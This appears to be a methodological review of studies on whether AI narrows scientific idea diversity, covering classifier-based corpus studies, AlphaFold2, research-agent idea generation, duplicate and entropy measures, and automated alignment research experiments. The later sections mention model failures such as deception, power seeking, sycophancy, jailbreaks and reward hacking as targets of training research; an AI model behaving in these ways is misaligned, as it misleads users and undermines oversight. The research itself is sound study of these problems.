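The classifier's F1 score provides little information about how many AI papers it missed in the corpus. Among 60 medical papers from before 2015 in the expert sample, F1 was 0.978, which is possible only if at least 22 of them used AI. The sample therefore had a much higher share of AI papers than the corpus. If 1% of the papers classified as not using AI did use it, the classifier missed about 410,000 AI papers, more than it found. These would hardly affect the spread of the much larger comparison group, but the AI papers it did find may be unusually similar in wording.

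The main problem for AI-assisted research, in the sense used here, is what counts as AI. The classifier finds papers that use AI as a research tool, and the most common methods over the whole period include support vector machines and principal component analysis, statistical techniques that predate large language models by decades. Even in the 2025 papers, language models ranked third, behind convolutional neural networks and support vector machines. A chemist who asked a chatbot for a project and then ran an ordinary laboratory experiment would count as a non-AI scientist. So the consistent result since 2023 is not a test of whether language models narrow people's choice of ideas.

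### Fewer citations among followers

Hao and colleagues also measured how often papers that cite the same work cite one another. If n papers cite a work, and k pairs of them are linked by a citation, then

engagement = 2k / (n(n − 1))

This was 22% lower for papers citing AI work. The study describes these papers as "lonely crowds" that gather around popular topics without building on each other's results.

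Popularity alone could produce this difference. If each citing paper cites two of the others, engagement is 40/190, or 21%, with 20 citing papers, but 80/780, or 10%, with 40. AI papers receive nearly twice as many citations a year as other papers, and the formula doesn't correct for this. A fair comparison would use papers with similar numbers of citations.

The drop in engagement could also have a benign cause, the spread of a method to more topics. Hao and colleagues measured how far citing papers lie from the work they cite, and found that the papers citing AI work covered a 3.46% wider range. Researchers in unrelated areas who borrow the same technique have little reason to cite each other, so the spread of a method would both widen the range and lower engagement.

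Their evidence of duplicated work comes from 590 million pairs of papers that cite the same source. The closest pairs that don't cite each other are 76.5% closer together than the closest pairs that do. But there are ten times as many pairs that don't cite each other, so their minimum distance would tend to be smaller anyway. Some of these very close pairs could also be two database records of the same article.

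### Protein research after AlphaFold2

One AI tool seems to have had the opposite effect. AlphaFold2, released in 2021, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence. In *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) tracked 245,396 structures that biologists had determined by experiment. They clustered proteins whose sequences were at least 70% identical, and called a structure novel if nobody had deposited one from its cluster before the preceding year. This measure doesn't depend on the wording of abstracts.

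Before AlphaFold2, the share of novel structures was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. Afterwards the trend was statistically indistinguishable from flat, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the old trend line. The decline stopped only among proteins for which AlphaFold2 makes confident predictions. Papers citing AlphaFold2 targeted 38.3% more novel proteins than other papers from the same period.

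The change also extended to biologists who use structures but don't determine them. By 2025, papers that use structural knowledge had become 5.2 percentage points more likely to study genes without a known structure, relative to papers that mention genes but don't use structural knowledge. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that laboratories were reopening after COVID-19 and that other AI models for proteins appeared at the same time, so they don't claim to have isolated AlphaFold2's effect.

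Their explanation depends on where a tool helps most. Let z be a project's distance from existing knowledge, and let h(z) be the researcher's perceived chance of success. The gain from the tool is

r(z) = h(z) with AI / h(z) without AI

If a tool raises the chance of success from 60% to 66% on familiar proteins and from 5% to 15% on obscure ones, the ratio of the new chance to the old, r, is 1.1 for familiar proteins and 3 for obscure ones. Obscure proteins then become relatively more attractive. If r instead falls with distance from well-studied proteins, researchers have more reason to stay near them.

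This finding counts against the assumption that a model trained on past research must draw people back towards what is already well known. It doesn't refute Hao and colleagues, who compared the texts of AI users and non-users across many tools and several decades. AlphaFold2 could have widened the range of proteins under study while making the abstracts about them more alike.

### Ideas from research agents

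*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) studied systems that generate the ideas themselves. In each run, a system was given the titles and abstracts of five related papers from one of 155 research areas in 12 fields, and had to propose a new research question and method.

Tang and Yang tested five frameworks for generating ideas, each with five language models. The simplest framework was a single prompt with no literature search. AI Scientist repeatedly criticizes and revises its own proposal, while ResearchAgent develops the problem, method and experiments in stages. In Agent Laboratory, a simulated postdoc and PhD student discuss a plan, and Co-Scientist runs a tournament between hypotheses. The 232,800 runs produced 219,655 usable ideas.

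One of the five models, Gemma-4-31B-IT, extracted the research question and method from every idea and paper to put them all in the same form, and only these extracts were embedded. The AI ideas scored lower than human papers on all four measures.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers | Which human papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth (mean pairwise distance within a research area) | 0.554 | 0.599 | The starting papers |
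| Distance from the centroid of the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 | Later papers citing at least one of the five |
| Share of next year's commonest keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% | Later papers citing at least one of the five |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 | Later papers citing at least one of the five |

Breadth is the measure most relevant to narrowing. The gap of 0.045 is a 7.5% reduction, and it appeared for every framework and model and in every field except mathematics. Tang and Yang also found it using distances to the centroid, but these measure almost the same thing as mean pairwise distance. Using several frameworks recovered about two-fifths of the lost breadth, since ideas from different frameworks were 0.572 apart on average.

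The comparison with published papers is a weak point because each AI idea draws on five papers, and blends of texts are more similar to one another than single texts are. Suppose papers from the same starting set have a similarity of 0.6, and papers from different sets have a similarity of 0.401, which corresponds to the human breadth of 0.599. If each idea were an exact average of its five papers, ideas from different sets would be only 0.41 apart. The AI ideas were much more varied than that, so even mild blending could explain the gap of 0.045. Scientists given the same five papers and the same instructions would be a better comparison group, since they would presumably blend the papers too.

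The distance comparison has a similar imbalance, because the systems had to start from all five papers, while a later human paper was included if it cited just one of them, perhaps in passing. Distances also varied more between frameworks (from 0.265 for the single prompt to 0.382 for Agent Laboratory) than between AI ideas and human papers overall.

Agent Laboratory's ideas moved farthest from the starting papers but had the lowest breadth of any framework, at 0.541. The framework prompts for "what machine learning models to use" even when the topic is pancreatic cancer or offshore wind power. That instruction could easily make ideas less like their sources and more like one another.

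Four of the five models were open-weight models with 8 to 35 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading systems. The fifth, GPT-5.4, had only 2,400 runs, all starting from 2022 papers. Its breadth was 0.518, compared with 0.585 for human papers, the largest gap of the five models. This is some evidence against the hope that stronger models will be more varied, but it comes from one model and one year.

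### Keywords, citations and new questions

Tang and Yang call the third measure frontier alignment. They list the 10% of keywords that appear most often in a field's papers the following year, then calculate how much of that list the AI ideas' combined keywords cover.

A larger pool of documents will almost always cover more of the list. Human papers covered 14.2% of it in the small GPT-5.4 comparison and 39.1% in most of the larger ones. So the coverage figures are meaningful only when both sides have the same number of documents. Tang and Yang report that the two sides had nearly the same number of keywords per document, but they don't report the number of documents.

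Even with equal numbers, coverage measures agreement with next year's majority. A hundred ideas about neglected questions could be very diverse and still cover almost none of the list. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, had the highest coverage of the five, which makes it doubtful that coverage reflects an ability to predict where science is going.

A human paper's citation score is the logarithm of one plus its citation count, minus the average for papers from the same area and year, so an average paper scores 0. An AI idea has no citations, so Tang and Yang give it the average score of the 20 most similar human papers.

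The AI ideas' score of 0.387 is 21.3% below the human score of 0.492, but this percentage means little because zero represents the average paper. If the logarithms are natural, the difference of 0.105 corresponds to about 11% more citations, and both groups are well above average. The overall AI score is also puzzling because it is lower than the scores of all five frameworks, which range from 0.411 to 0.427. Their simple average is 0.419, which would reduce the gap by about a third.

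A more basic problem is that the human papers received their own citation scores and not those of their neighbours, according to the main text and the results table, although the formula in the supplement applies the neighbour method to both groups. Tang and Yang tested the neighbour method on 16,500 human papers. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.155 and an ordinary correlation of 0.166 with the papers' own scores, so neighbours explain less than 3% of the variation. Well-cited papers must often have ordinary neighbours, and the gap might have disappeared or reversed if Tang and Yang had also scored the later human papers by their neighbours.

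They also asked which part of each idea was new. Only 10.5% of the AI ideas had a research question absent from the five starting papers, while 90.4% had a new method. There is no comparable figure for human ideas, and most human-written papers may also apply a new method to a familiar question.

The labels may be poor. Three language models agreed unanimously on 74.0% of the research-question labels, a level of agreement Tang and Yang consider reliable. But if each model had called a random 10.5% of questions new, all three would have agreed 71.8% of the time, because most answers would be "not new". For methods, the same calculation gives 74.0%, against an observed 77.6%. These chance figures could change somewhat if the models used the "new" label at different rates. Still, I wouldn't rely on the labels to decide whether a particular idea asks a new question.

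### Grant proposals

The study closest to ordinary AI assistance is *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026), which looks at scientists' grant proposals. It covers private submissions and public awards at two US agencies, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The researchers estimated how much each text involved a language model. They then measured the text's distance from the abstracts that the same agency had funded the year before, and converted the distances into percentiles within each year.

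An increase in language model use from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about 5 points for NSF awards and about 4 for NIH awards. Distinctiveness also fell with greater use in the private submissions. The analysis adjusts for year, field and funding amount, and compares grants by the same investigator, so a tendency for conventional scientists to use more AI can't explain the result. But the same investigator might rely on a model more for a routine proposal than for an ambitious one, which would produce the same pattern.

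Phrasing is less likely to explain this result than those of most embedding studies. When the researchers had a language model rewrite abstracts, average distinctiveness hardly changed. This is good evidence that polishing alone doesn't move a text towards the centre, at least with their embedding model.

The percentiles are ranks, so they average about 50 every year, which limits what the study can show about a whole agency's portfolio. If language models made every proposal less distinctive by the same amount, no percentile would change. The study concludes that the portfolio is shifting towards the centre of recently funded work, but that also assumes that proposals with little AI involvement have not become more distinctive. Distance from last year's awards is also closer to novelty than to diversity.

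### What applies to alignment research

None of these studies looks at alignment research separately. Hao and colleagues left out computer science and mathematics because most work on developing AI methods appears there, and that would also exclude much of alignment research. Tang and Yang include computer science and found a breadth gap of 0.032 there, but the areas they list are subjects like error-correcting codes and image fusion.

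Hao and colleagues' method wouldn't work for alignment research either. Nearly every alignment paper mentions neural networks or language models, so their classifier would label almost all of them as AI research, whether or not a model had helped choose the idea. Their procedure also needs 1,000 papers in each group, which is a lot for a small field.

The proposed mechanisms are more useful than the effect sizes. In alignment research, questions that can be scored automatically probably play the role of abundant data. An example is whether a training method lowers a model's rate of deceptive answers on a benchmark. Agents can try hundreds of variations on such a question, but they may help much less with deciding whether the benchmark measures deception. Sun and colleagues' r would then be highest for questions that are already well specified, which would give researchers a reason to move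 towards them even if the agents' proposals were quite varied. Nobody has measured r for alignment problems, so this is only a hypothesis.

Tang and Yang's result on breadth fits with Anthropic's observation that its automated alignment researchers settled on similar ideas unless they had different starting points. But Tang and Yang's agents only wrote proposals, while Anthropic's ran experiments and revised their plans. Experimental results could make agents' ideas more varied, if different early findings lead them in different directions, or more alike, if one approach quickly gets the best score. An embedding study of initial proposals can't detect either effect.

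## Counting repeated ideas and distinct approaches

A count shows how many different ideas a set contains, which a mean distance between texts does not, but it requires a rule for when two proposals are the same idea. One way is to discard every proposal whose similarity to an earlier one exceeds a threshold, and count the rest. Another is to sort the proposals into method families and measure how evenly they are spread across them. Two studies of automated alignment researchers, from April and August 2026, used method families. They are probably the most direct evidence available on how widely AI agents search when working on an alignment problem.

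### Setting a threshold for duplicates

The best-known duplicate count, now mainly of historical interest, comes from Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 4,000 short research ideas on each of seven topics, such as safety and factuality, all concerned with better ways of prompting language models. They embedded every idea and counted it as a duplicate if its cosine similarity to any earlier idea on the same topic was above 0.8. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas (5%) were not duplicates. The share of new ideas fell as the model generated more, and the total number of distinct ideas levelled off, even though the prompt listed the titles of all previous ideas and asked the model not to repeat them. Expert reviewers still rated the model's best ideas as more novel than human ones.

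Si and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.8 after inspecting ideas by hand. Such an inspection has to be very accurate. Suppose that all 4,000 ideas were different, but the threshold wrongly matched one pair in every 200. If these errors were independent, the 1,000th idea would have a 99% chance of matching at least one earlier idea. Only about 200 ideas would be counted as distinct, and the running total would level off, as it would if the model could produce only 200 different ideas. Someone who checked 100 random pairs would have a 61% chance of seeing no errors.

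It is better to have judges who don't know the similarity scores check pairs that fall just above or just below the threshold. An error above the threshold merges two different ideas, and an error below it counts the same idea twice. The analyst can then move the threshold slightly in each direction and see whether the conclusion changes.

The count can also depend on the order of the ideas. Suppose the embeddings of ideas A, B and C lie in one plane, with B between A and C and 30° from each. The cosine of 30° is 0.87, so B matches both. A and C are 60° apart, and the cosine of 60° is 0.5, so they don't match. If the ideas arrive in the order A, B, C, the rule counts one distinct idea, because B matches A and C matches B. If they arrive in the order A, C, B, it counts two. Averaging over many random orders makes the count reproducible, but somebody still has to decide whether A and C are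 the same idea.

People can also sort the ideas. In *Creativity in social networks is enhanced by 'Goldilocks' dispersal of ideators' visibility* (2021), one researcher put identical answers from a creativity exercise into numbered bins, and two assistants independently binned the answers of a random quarter of the participants. The coders' counts of non-redundant ideas per participant correlated at 0.83, which is good agreement on totals. But two coders can reach the same total while disagreeing about which ideas are repeats, so comparing their decisions on each pair of ideas would be more useful for a duplicate count.

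Human readers are especially useful when repeated ideas have different names. *ResearchGym* (2026) tested agents on five real machine-learning research tasks. On continual learning (teaching a model new tasks without losing the old ones), all four of the agents' methods combined LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to a frozen model, with a penalty for changing important weights. On a task about explaining predictions from time series, four of the five methods were variants of one existing technique. A threshold on whole-text similarity could easily have missed these repeats because the names and details differed.

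### Estimating the size of the pool

Duplicate rates from sets of different sizes aren't comparable, because the share of unique ideas falls as a set grows and each new idea has more earlier ones to match. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a newer rate, but for GPT-4o, which, like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dates from 2024. With a threshold of 0.80, 47.8% of 990 ideas from GPT-4o's default setting were unique, compared with 98.8% of 990 human ideas. GPT-4o's share is nearly ten times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but the tasks and set sizes were different, so the two figures don't show that its ideas are nearly ten times as varied.

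The prompt also made a large difference. When GPT-4o took on different personas and reasoned step by step, its share of unique ideas was higher than the human share. But on a second measure, based on average similarity, the human ideas scored better than those from every model condition. Whether people or the best prompt did better therefore depends on the measure, but the default setting did worst on both.

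To correct for the size of the set, an analyst can estimate how many ideas there are to find. Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, studied people who search for ideas in parallel, without knowing what the others have found. Suppose there are N possible ideas, all equally likely to come up. The chance that a particular idea is still missing after n proposals is (1 − 1/N)^n, or approximately e^(−n/N). The expected number of distinct ideas is therefore

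distinct = N(1 − e^(−n/N))

If 100 proposals contain 80 distinct ideas, the estimated total number of distinct ideas, N, is about 215, and 1,000 proposals would yield only about 213 of them. From five data sets with 1,368 ideas in total, Kornish and Ulrich estimated that the narrowest domain had about 1,000 distinct ideas and the broader ones had more than 2,000.

The formula gives a pool of about 580 ideas for GPT-4o at its default setting. If the model had written 4,000 ideas instead of 990, the share of unique ones would have been about 14%, without any change in its behaviour. The estimate for the human ideas is about 41,000, but it is imprecise because the sample contains only 12 duplicates. Chance variation in that number alone would allow anything from about 23,000 to 79,000.

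*Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) applies the same approach to language models and compares it to how ecologists estimate the number of fish in a pond from how often they catch the same fish again. It warns that the result is the number of ideas one technique can reach, not the number that exist. A different prompt may have a different pool of ideas. Without a human comparison, an estimate of 200 ideas for a model on an alignment problem would not show narrowing, because human researchers might have thought of 50 or 5,000.

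The formula also assumes that proposals are independent, which is false when the prompt lists earlier ideas or agents read each other's results. Its assumption of equal probabilities is usually wrong too, and makes the estimate too low.

Suppose 10 common ideas make up half of a model's output, and 1,000 rarer ideas each make up an equal share of the other half. The true pool is 1,010 ideas. The table shows what an analyst would find on average.

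| Measure | From 100 proposals | From 1,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct ideas | 59 | 404 |
| Share that are distinct | 59% | 40% |
| Estimated pool | 85 | 454 |
| Chance that two proposals match | 2.5% | 2.5% |

With 100 proposals, almost all the repeats come from the ten favourites, but the formula counts them as evidence that the whole pool is nearly exhausted. It predicts 85 distinct ideas in 1,000 proposals, but there would be about 404. Even the larger sample gives less than half the true pool.

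### The chance that two ideas match

The last row of the table is steadier. To estimate it, divide the number of matching pairs by the number of all pairs. If idea i has probability p_i, the expected result is

match chance = Σ p_i²

The probability that two ideas drawn at random from a model are the same doesn't depend on the sample size or the order of the ideas, although a larger sample gives a more precise estimate. It is also easy to interpret, as the probability that two researchers who each ask the model for one project will get the same one. With all distances between different ideas set to 1, it equals 1 − 2D, where D is Stirling's diversity index.

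A large set of ideas can have a high duplicate rate even when any two of them rarely match. If a model draws from a pool of 200 equally likely ideas, two random proposals match only 0.5% of the time, yet 95% of a set of 4,000 would repeat an earlier proposal. If a few dozen researchers each took one proposal from this model, most would get different projects, but thousands of agents doing the same would constantly repeat each other.

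But rare ideas barely affect the match chance. In the example, doubling the number of rare ideas from 1,000 to 2,000, while they still make up half the output, lowers it only from 2.53% to 2.51%. It therefore helps to also report the number of distinct ideas or categories, again averaged over random subsets of equal size, a procedure ecologists call rarefaction. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* found an average of 26.3 categories in random draws of 100 human ideas and 18.8 in draws of 100 GPT-4o ideas.

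*Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) takes both precautions. It estimates how crowded ideas are in matched human and model samples, separately for each task, and checks whether the estimate changes as the sample grows. The models include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the tasks are short stories, uses for everyday objects and product slogans. The same design would work for alignment proposals if somebody collected enough human-written proposals on the same questions.

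### Entropy over method families

When every proposal addresses the same problem, the more useful question is how many kinds of approach the set contains. Shannon entropy combines the number of families with how evenly the proposals are spread over them:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Here p_i is the share of proposals in family i. If nine agents work in nine different families, the entropy is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. If seven work in one family and the other two each work in a separate family, the entropy is 0.99 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally used families that would produce the same entropy, which is 9 in the first case and about 2 in the second.

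The way an analyst groups approaches into families can change the measured diversity. Suppose three agents use one kind of self-training, three use a second kind and three use a third. The entropy is 1.58 bits if the analyst counts these as three families and 0 if the analyst counts them all as one. Neither grouping is wrong, so a claim that agents have converged is hard to interpret without the list of families.

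Entropy also depends on the number of agents. Nine agents can't occupy more than nine of eleven families, and if they choose at random, some will pick the same one. Their average entropy would then be about 2.5 bits, although the maximum for eleven families is 3.46. If four agents finish early, the average for the remaining five falls to about 2.0 bits, even though nobody has changed approach.

Evenness is the entropy divided by its maximum, which puts problems with different numbers of families on the same scale. With K families, an evenness of 0.5 means the entropy is the same as if √K families were used equally, for example three out of nine.

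### Nine agents on one problem

Anthropic used this measure in the April 2026 experiment in which agents settled on similar ideas unless they had different starting points (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The problem was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weaker model, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers.

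In each of two conditions, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel and shared their findings and code. In one condition, each copy received its own vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. In the other, the copies chose their own directions. Claude then assigned every idea to one of eleven families, including self-training, data filtering, distillation and "other". At each step, Wen and colleagues computed the entropy of the families across all the copies still working.

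Agents without assigned directions soon concentrated on a few families of ideas, especially self-training, and entropy collapsed. Entropy did not collapse in the team with assigned directions, which also reached a score of 0.97. The undirected team made much less progress but still scored almost triple the 0.23 that two human researchers achieved by tuning four existing methods for seven days.

The agents could read each other's results, so they might have converged by copying. However, when Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began, self-training again dominated. More rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced this skew but didn't remove it. At least part of the convergence therefore seems to come from the model's initial proposals.

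Each condition had only one team, so the difference could partly reflect luck. The confidence bands come from resampling the agents as if they were independent, but they were not, because they shared a forum. The high entropy at the start of the directed run is unsurprising, since several of the assigned directions correspond closely to families on the list, but the fact that it stayed high is informative.

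Entropy measured at a single moment can also miss variety over time. If all nine agents moved together from one family to the next, entropy would be 0 at every step, even though the team would eventually try all eleven. Entropy at each moment is useful for spotting wasted parallel work, but measuring how much of the problem the team explored requires the entropy of all its ideas over the whole run.

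### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a larger experiment, run in August. It covered ten ways models misbehave, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 read a shared survey of the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a small model. The copies posted their results to a shared leaderboard and worked for up to 48 hours. Each method was scored by what share it closed of the gap between the untrained model's performance and perfect performance, combined over three to five benchmarks.

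The experiment produced 1,601 methods. For each failure, Claude Opus 4.8 listed seven to ten method families from the literature, and the researchers had every method labelled with one of them. They measured evenness as the entropy in a sliding window of 41 methods, divided by the maximum for that failure. Averaged over the ten runs, evenness stayed near 0.5, which is equivalent to about three equally used families, and drifted down slightly.

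A second breakdown, by training technique, shows much stronger convergence within some failures. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. But the most common technique differed between failures. Over all 1,601 methods, 56% used supervised fine-tuning, 28% used preference optimization and 14% used self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. Pooling the ten failures therefore makes the approaches look moderately varied and hides how nearly uniform they are within some failures.

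The agents did sometimes change approach. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, they switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimization around the middle of the run, once the latter performed better. They did the same for a failure in which models conceal their uncertainty.

The 98% figure also leaves out variation that may have mattered. About 74% of the methods in the main sycophancy run used activation steering, which adds or removes a direction in the model's internal activations. The agents typically used it to make a less sycophantic version of the model, then trained the original on that version's answers. In a separate run that allowed self-distillation but not steering, the best method closed 18.7% of the gap, compared with 26.4% in the main run. Each result comes from a single run, and the restricted run banned other techniques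 too. Still, some of the most valuable exploration seems to have happened within what the breakdown counts as one training method.

### Diversity and performance

Chen and colleagues report that how broadly the agents explored didn't correlate with their performance, since diversity stayed roughly flat while scores kept rising. This is weak evidence because their chart tracks the best score so far, which can never fall and so would rise alongside almost any diversity curve. They also observe that the runs reached about 80% of their final scores in the first quarter, which they attribute to early exploration. But average evenness was about the same later, and most searches find the easy gains first.

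A better test is to change the diversity deliberately, which they did for jailbreaks. They had already collected method proposals from researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety. In one type of team, the agents started without a proposal. In another, all five agents started with the same proposal, and in a third, each agent started with a different one. They ran each type seven times.

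In windows of eleven methods sorted into eight families, the entropy for teams with five different ideas began at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams that shared one idea. The advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three types of team were near 0.4 bits. A window with ten methods in one family and one in another has an entropy of 0.44 bits, so by then the teams were working almost entirely within one family. The three types had similar scores, and the teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead.

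The August experiment shows that varied starting points weren't enough to keep the search broad. It doesn't show whether lasting diversity would have helped, because no team stayed diverse. In the April experiment, assigned directions kept the agents on different approaches, and the team that had them did much better. The two experiments used different models and problems. The August agents also received detailed proposals they could abandon, while the April agents received only vague directions. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

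Research on other machine-learning agents doesn't settle whether exploring more diverse solutions improves performance. In *FML-bench* (2025), agents that used the same language model tended to do better if they explored more diverse solutions. But when the same agent ran on different language models, diversity wasn't decisive, because the models also differed in reasoning and coding ability. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six agents on 18 tasks and found no significant association between solution diversity and final performance, though a comparison of only six agents could easily miss a modest association.

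Diversity can fall and then recover, which is one reason to expect no simple relationship. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) follows 10,000 experiments by Claude and Gemini agents. The entropy of their chosen configurations fell from about 2.8 after 400 experiments to 0.8 after 800, when the agents converged on one vision model, so a study that ended there would have reported a collapse. By about 1,800 experiments, entropy had risen to 3.8 because the system reserved part of its budget for diverse configurations.

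The same experiment is also evidence against a popular remedy, mixing models from different companies. Claude and Gemini initially explored different configurations but then moved towards the same high-scoring region. The researchers attribute this convergence to the leaderboard that both models could see. Removing shared results might preserve diversity, but it could also lower the best score. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum and leaderboard in a sycophancy run, the best score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, although they caution that repeated runs of the same set-up can differ by more than that.

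Repetition can be a sign of value. Kornish and Ulrich found that ideas with many similar neighbours tended to be more valuable, and that the least similar ideas were not generally the best. Judging whether a particular convergence is justified requires evidence about the approaches that the agents abandoned, which entropy doesn't provide.

### Requiring novel proposals

Chen and colleagues also tried to push the agents away from their usual methods. They repeated the searches on sycophancy and power seeking, but a method could proceed to training only if Claude Sonnet 5, with web search, rated it above 60 out of 100 for surprise. The agents could revise and resubmit rejected proposals any number of times.

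The novelty score of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The best human ideas scored 36 and 41. The filter nearly guaranteed this increase, since it let through only methods that a similar judge had already scored above 60. More interestingly, the agents met this requirement without losing performance on the benchmarks, where the filtered run did better than the original on sycophancy and equally well on power seeking.

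The results were mixed in Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour from another over several turns. The novel power-seeking method was much safer than the original winner, but the novel sycophancy method was worse than the original and barely better than no training. With one filtered run per failure, these results show that a novel method can do better or worse than the original in an audit, but not which outcome is more common.

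The filter also checks each proposal separately, so variants of a single surprising approach could all have passed. A filter for diversity would have to compare each proposal with those already accepted, for example to limit how many come from one family.

### Weaknesses of family labels

A list of families drawn from past literature has no category for a new kind of method, so the labelling model has to put it in the nearest existing family or in "other". If five agents invented five unrelated methods and all five went into "other", the entropy would be 0. Wen and colleagues call one method from the April experiment "alien", meaning unlike what people would normally propose. It scores each training example by how well the weak teacher's label fits the strong model's internal representation of the data, and keeps the better-scoring half. Because it selects training examples, it could easily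 be labelled as data filtering, alongside conventional methods.

Single labels also suit simple methods better than complex ones. The best-known ingredients of another April method include a probe of the model's internal states, confidence weighting, an evolutionary search and an average over 16 models. Each corresponds to a family on the list, so the label depends on which ingredient the labelling model picks as the main one. In the August experiment, the methods for every failure became more complex during a run, so later methods may look more alike than they are if they share a main ingredient but differ in the rest. Giving each method several labels would reduce this problem, as would measuring entropy separately for the training objective, the data and the additional techniques.

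*Auto Researching* avoids labelling by reading the categories directly from each experiment's configuration. It separates choices of architecture from choices of training settings, and the entropy of the architecture choices changed about 15 times faster. This approach works only when every option comes from a fixed list, so it doesn't work for an agent that writes its own training objective.

In both alignment experiments, Claude models both proposed and labelled the methods. If they overlook the same distinctions in both roles, the labels could make the agents look more uniform than they are. Random labelling mistakes make them look more diverse. Suppose there are ten families and every method belongs to the same one, but the labelling model puts 10% of the methods into the other nine at random. The measured entropy would be about 0.8 bits instead of 0, which could hide a complete collapse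 in diversity. A sensible check would have people and a model from another company label a sample without knowing which condition each method came from.

Averages can also hide a collapse. An average evenness of 0.5 could come from five runs at 1 and five at 0. Most of the August runs settled on a single mechanism partway through, while those on privacy, hallucination and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) kept exploring to the end. The number of runs that fall below a stated evenness would be more informative than the average.

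The length of the window also affects the result. If a team uses one family for the first half of a run and another for the second half, it never has more than one approach in use, but a window that spans the switch can have an entropy of up to 1 bit. In a short run, a window of 41 methods could cover nearly the whole run. The August study's analysis of training-set sizes includes only 34 methods for reward hacking. If that run wasn't much longer than that, the window would have included early methods until the end, which may explain part of the apparent exploration.

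Both experiments also fixed the research question and gave the agents a score to improve. Anthropic chose a problem with a single objective measure of success and points out that most alignment problems lack one. When nobody can rank the results, agents might converge less because they have less reason to abandon approaches that are doing badly, or they might converge more if only the model's habits guide them. Because the question was fixed, neither experiment could detect a narrowing in the questions researchers ask.

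Neither experiment measured how diverse a human team's ideas would be if it worked on the same problem for the same length of time. The 28 researchers in the August study submitted 30 ideas but couldn't revise them after seeing results. Human researchers can converge too. For deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method were both based on training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives without it.

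*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares language models' ideas with human ones across several scientific fields. For each of a set of published papers, the researchers reconstructed the context from which it might have arisen and asked language models for an idea based on that context. They then sorted the models' ideas and the papers' ideas into a taxonomy of motivations and methods. The models' ideas occupied a substantially narrower part of the taxonomy. They more often set out to connect separate literatures or combine existing approaches than the papers' ideas did, and this held across model families and fields.

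This taxonomy classifies ideas by their kind of contribution instead of their technique, so it can be used to compare ideas about different questions. That would make it useful for alignment research as a whole. But the human ideas had all become published papers, while the models' ideas hadn't been selected in this way. A context assembled from related work may also lead a model to combine that work. As with Tang and Yang's study, it would be fairer to compare the models' ideas with human researchers' first proposals from the same material.

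## Expert ratings of novelty

Experts can judge things that automatic metrics miss, such as whether a fluent proposal makes sense. Shahhosseini and colleagues call human experts the gold standard in most studies of scientific idea generation. But experts disagree widely about novelty. They also usually rate ideas one at a time, so their ratings are much less useful for measuring diversity.

### Setting up a fair comparison

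Si and colleagues, whose language model produced mostly duplicates when it wrote thousands of ideas, also ran a blind review. Several later studies have reused its ratings. The review involved 104 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Forty-nine wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas, with 24 doing both. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written an idea.

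Topics can distort such a comparison, because people and models may prefer different topics and reviewers may find some more exciting. Si and colleagues let each human writer choose one of seven topics and then had the model produce an idea on the same topic. All the proposals followed one template, from problem statement to fallback plan, and a language model rewrote them in a single style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time, which is chance. Si also checked by hand that the rewriting had preserved the content of every human idea. The AI proposals averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902, so a stricter design would also control for length.

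The reviewers scored novelty from 1 to 10 and explained each score. Written definitions of the scores help reviewers use the scale consistently. On the form from a follow-up study, a 5 means an idea's differences from existing work are too incremental to justify a new paper, and a 6 means they probably do justify one. Two to four people reviewed each idea. Every reviewer saw at least one AI idea and one human idea, so Si and colleagues could compare the scores that the same person gave to each kind.

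Other rating forms include more questions. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), raters summarized each idea in their own words, which can show whether they understood it. They also scored its obviousness separately from its novelty. An idea may be absent from the literature and still be the obvious next step.

### Higher scores for AI ideas

When every review is counted separately, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. Because reviews of the same idea aren't independent and some reviewers are more lenient than others, Si and colleagues ran two more analyses. Averaging the reviews of each idea first gave almost the same gap. Comparing each reviewer's average score for AI ideas with their average for human ideas gave a gap of 0.94 points across 70 reviewers. All three differences were statistically significant. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility,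 but that difference was not statistically significant.

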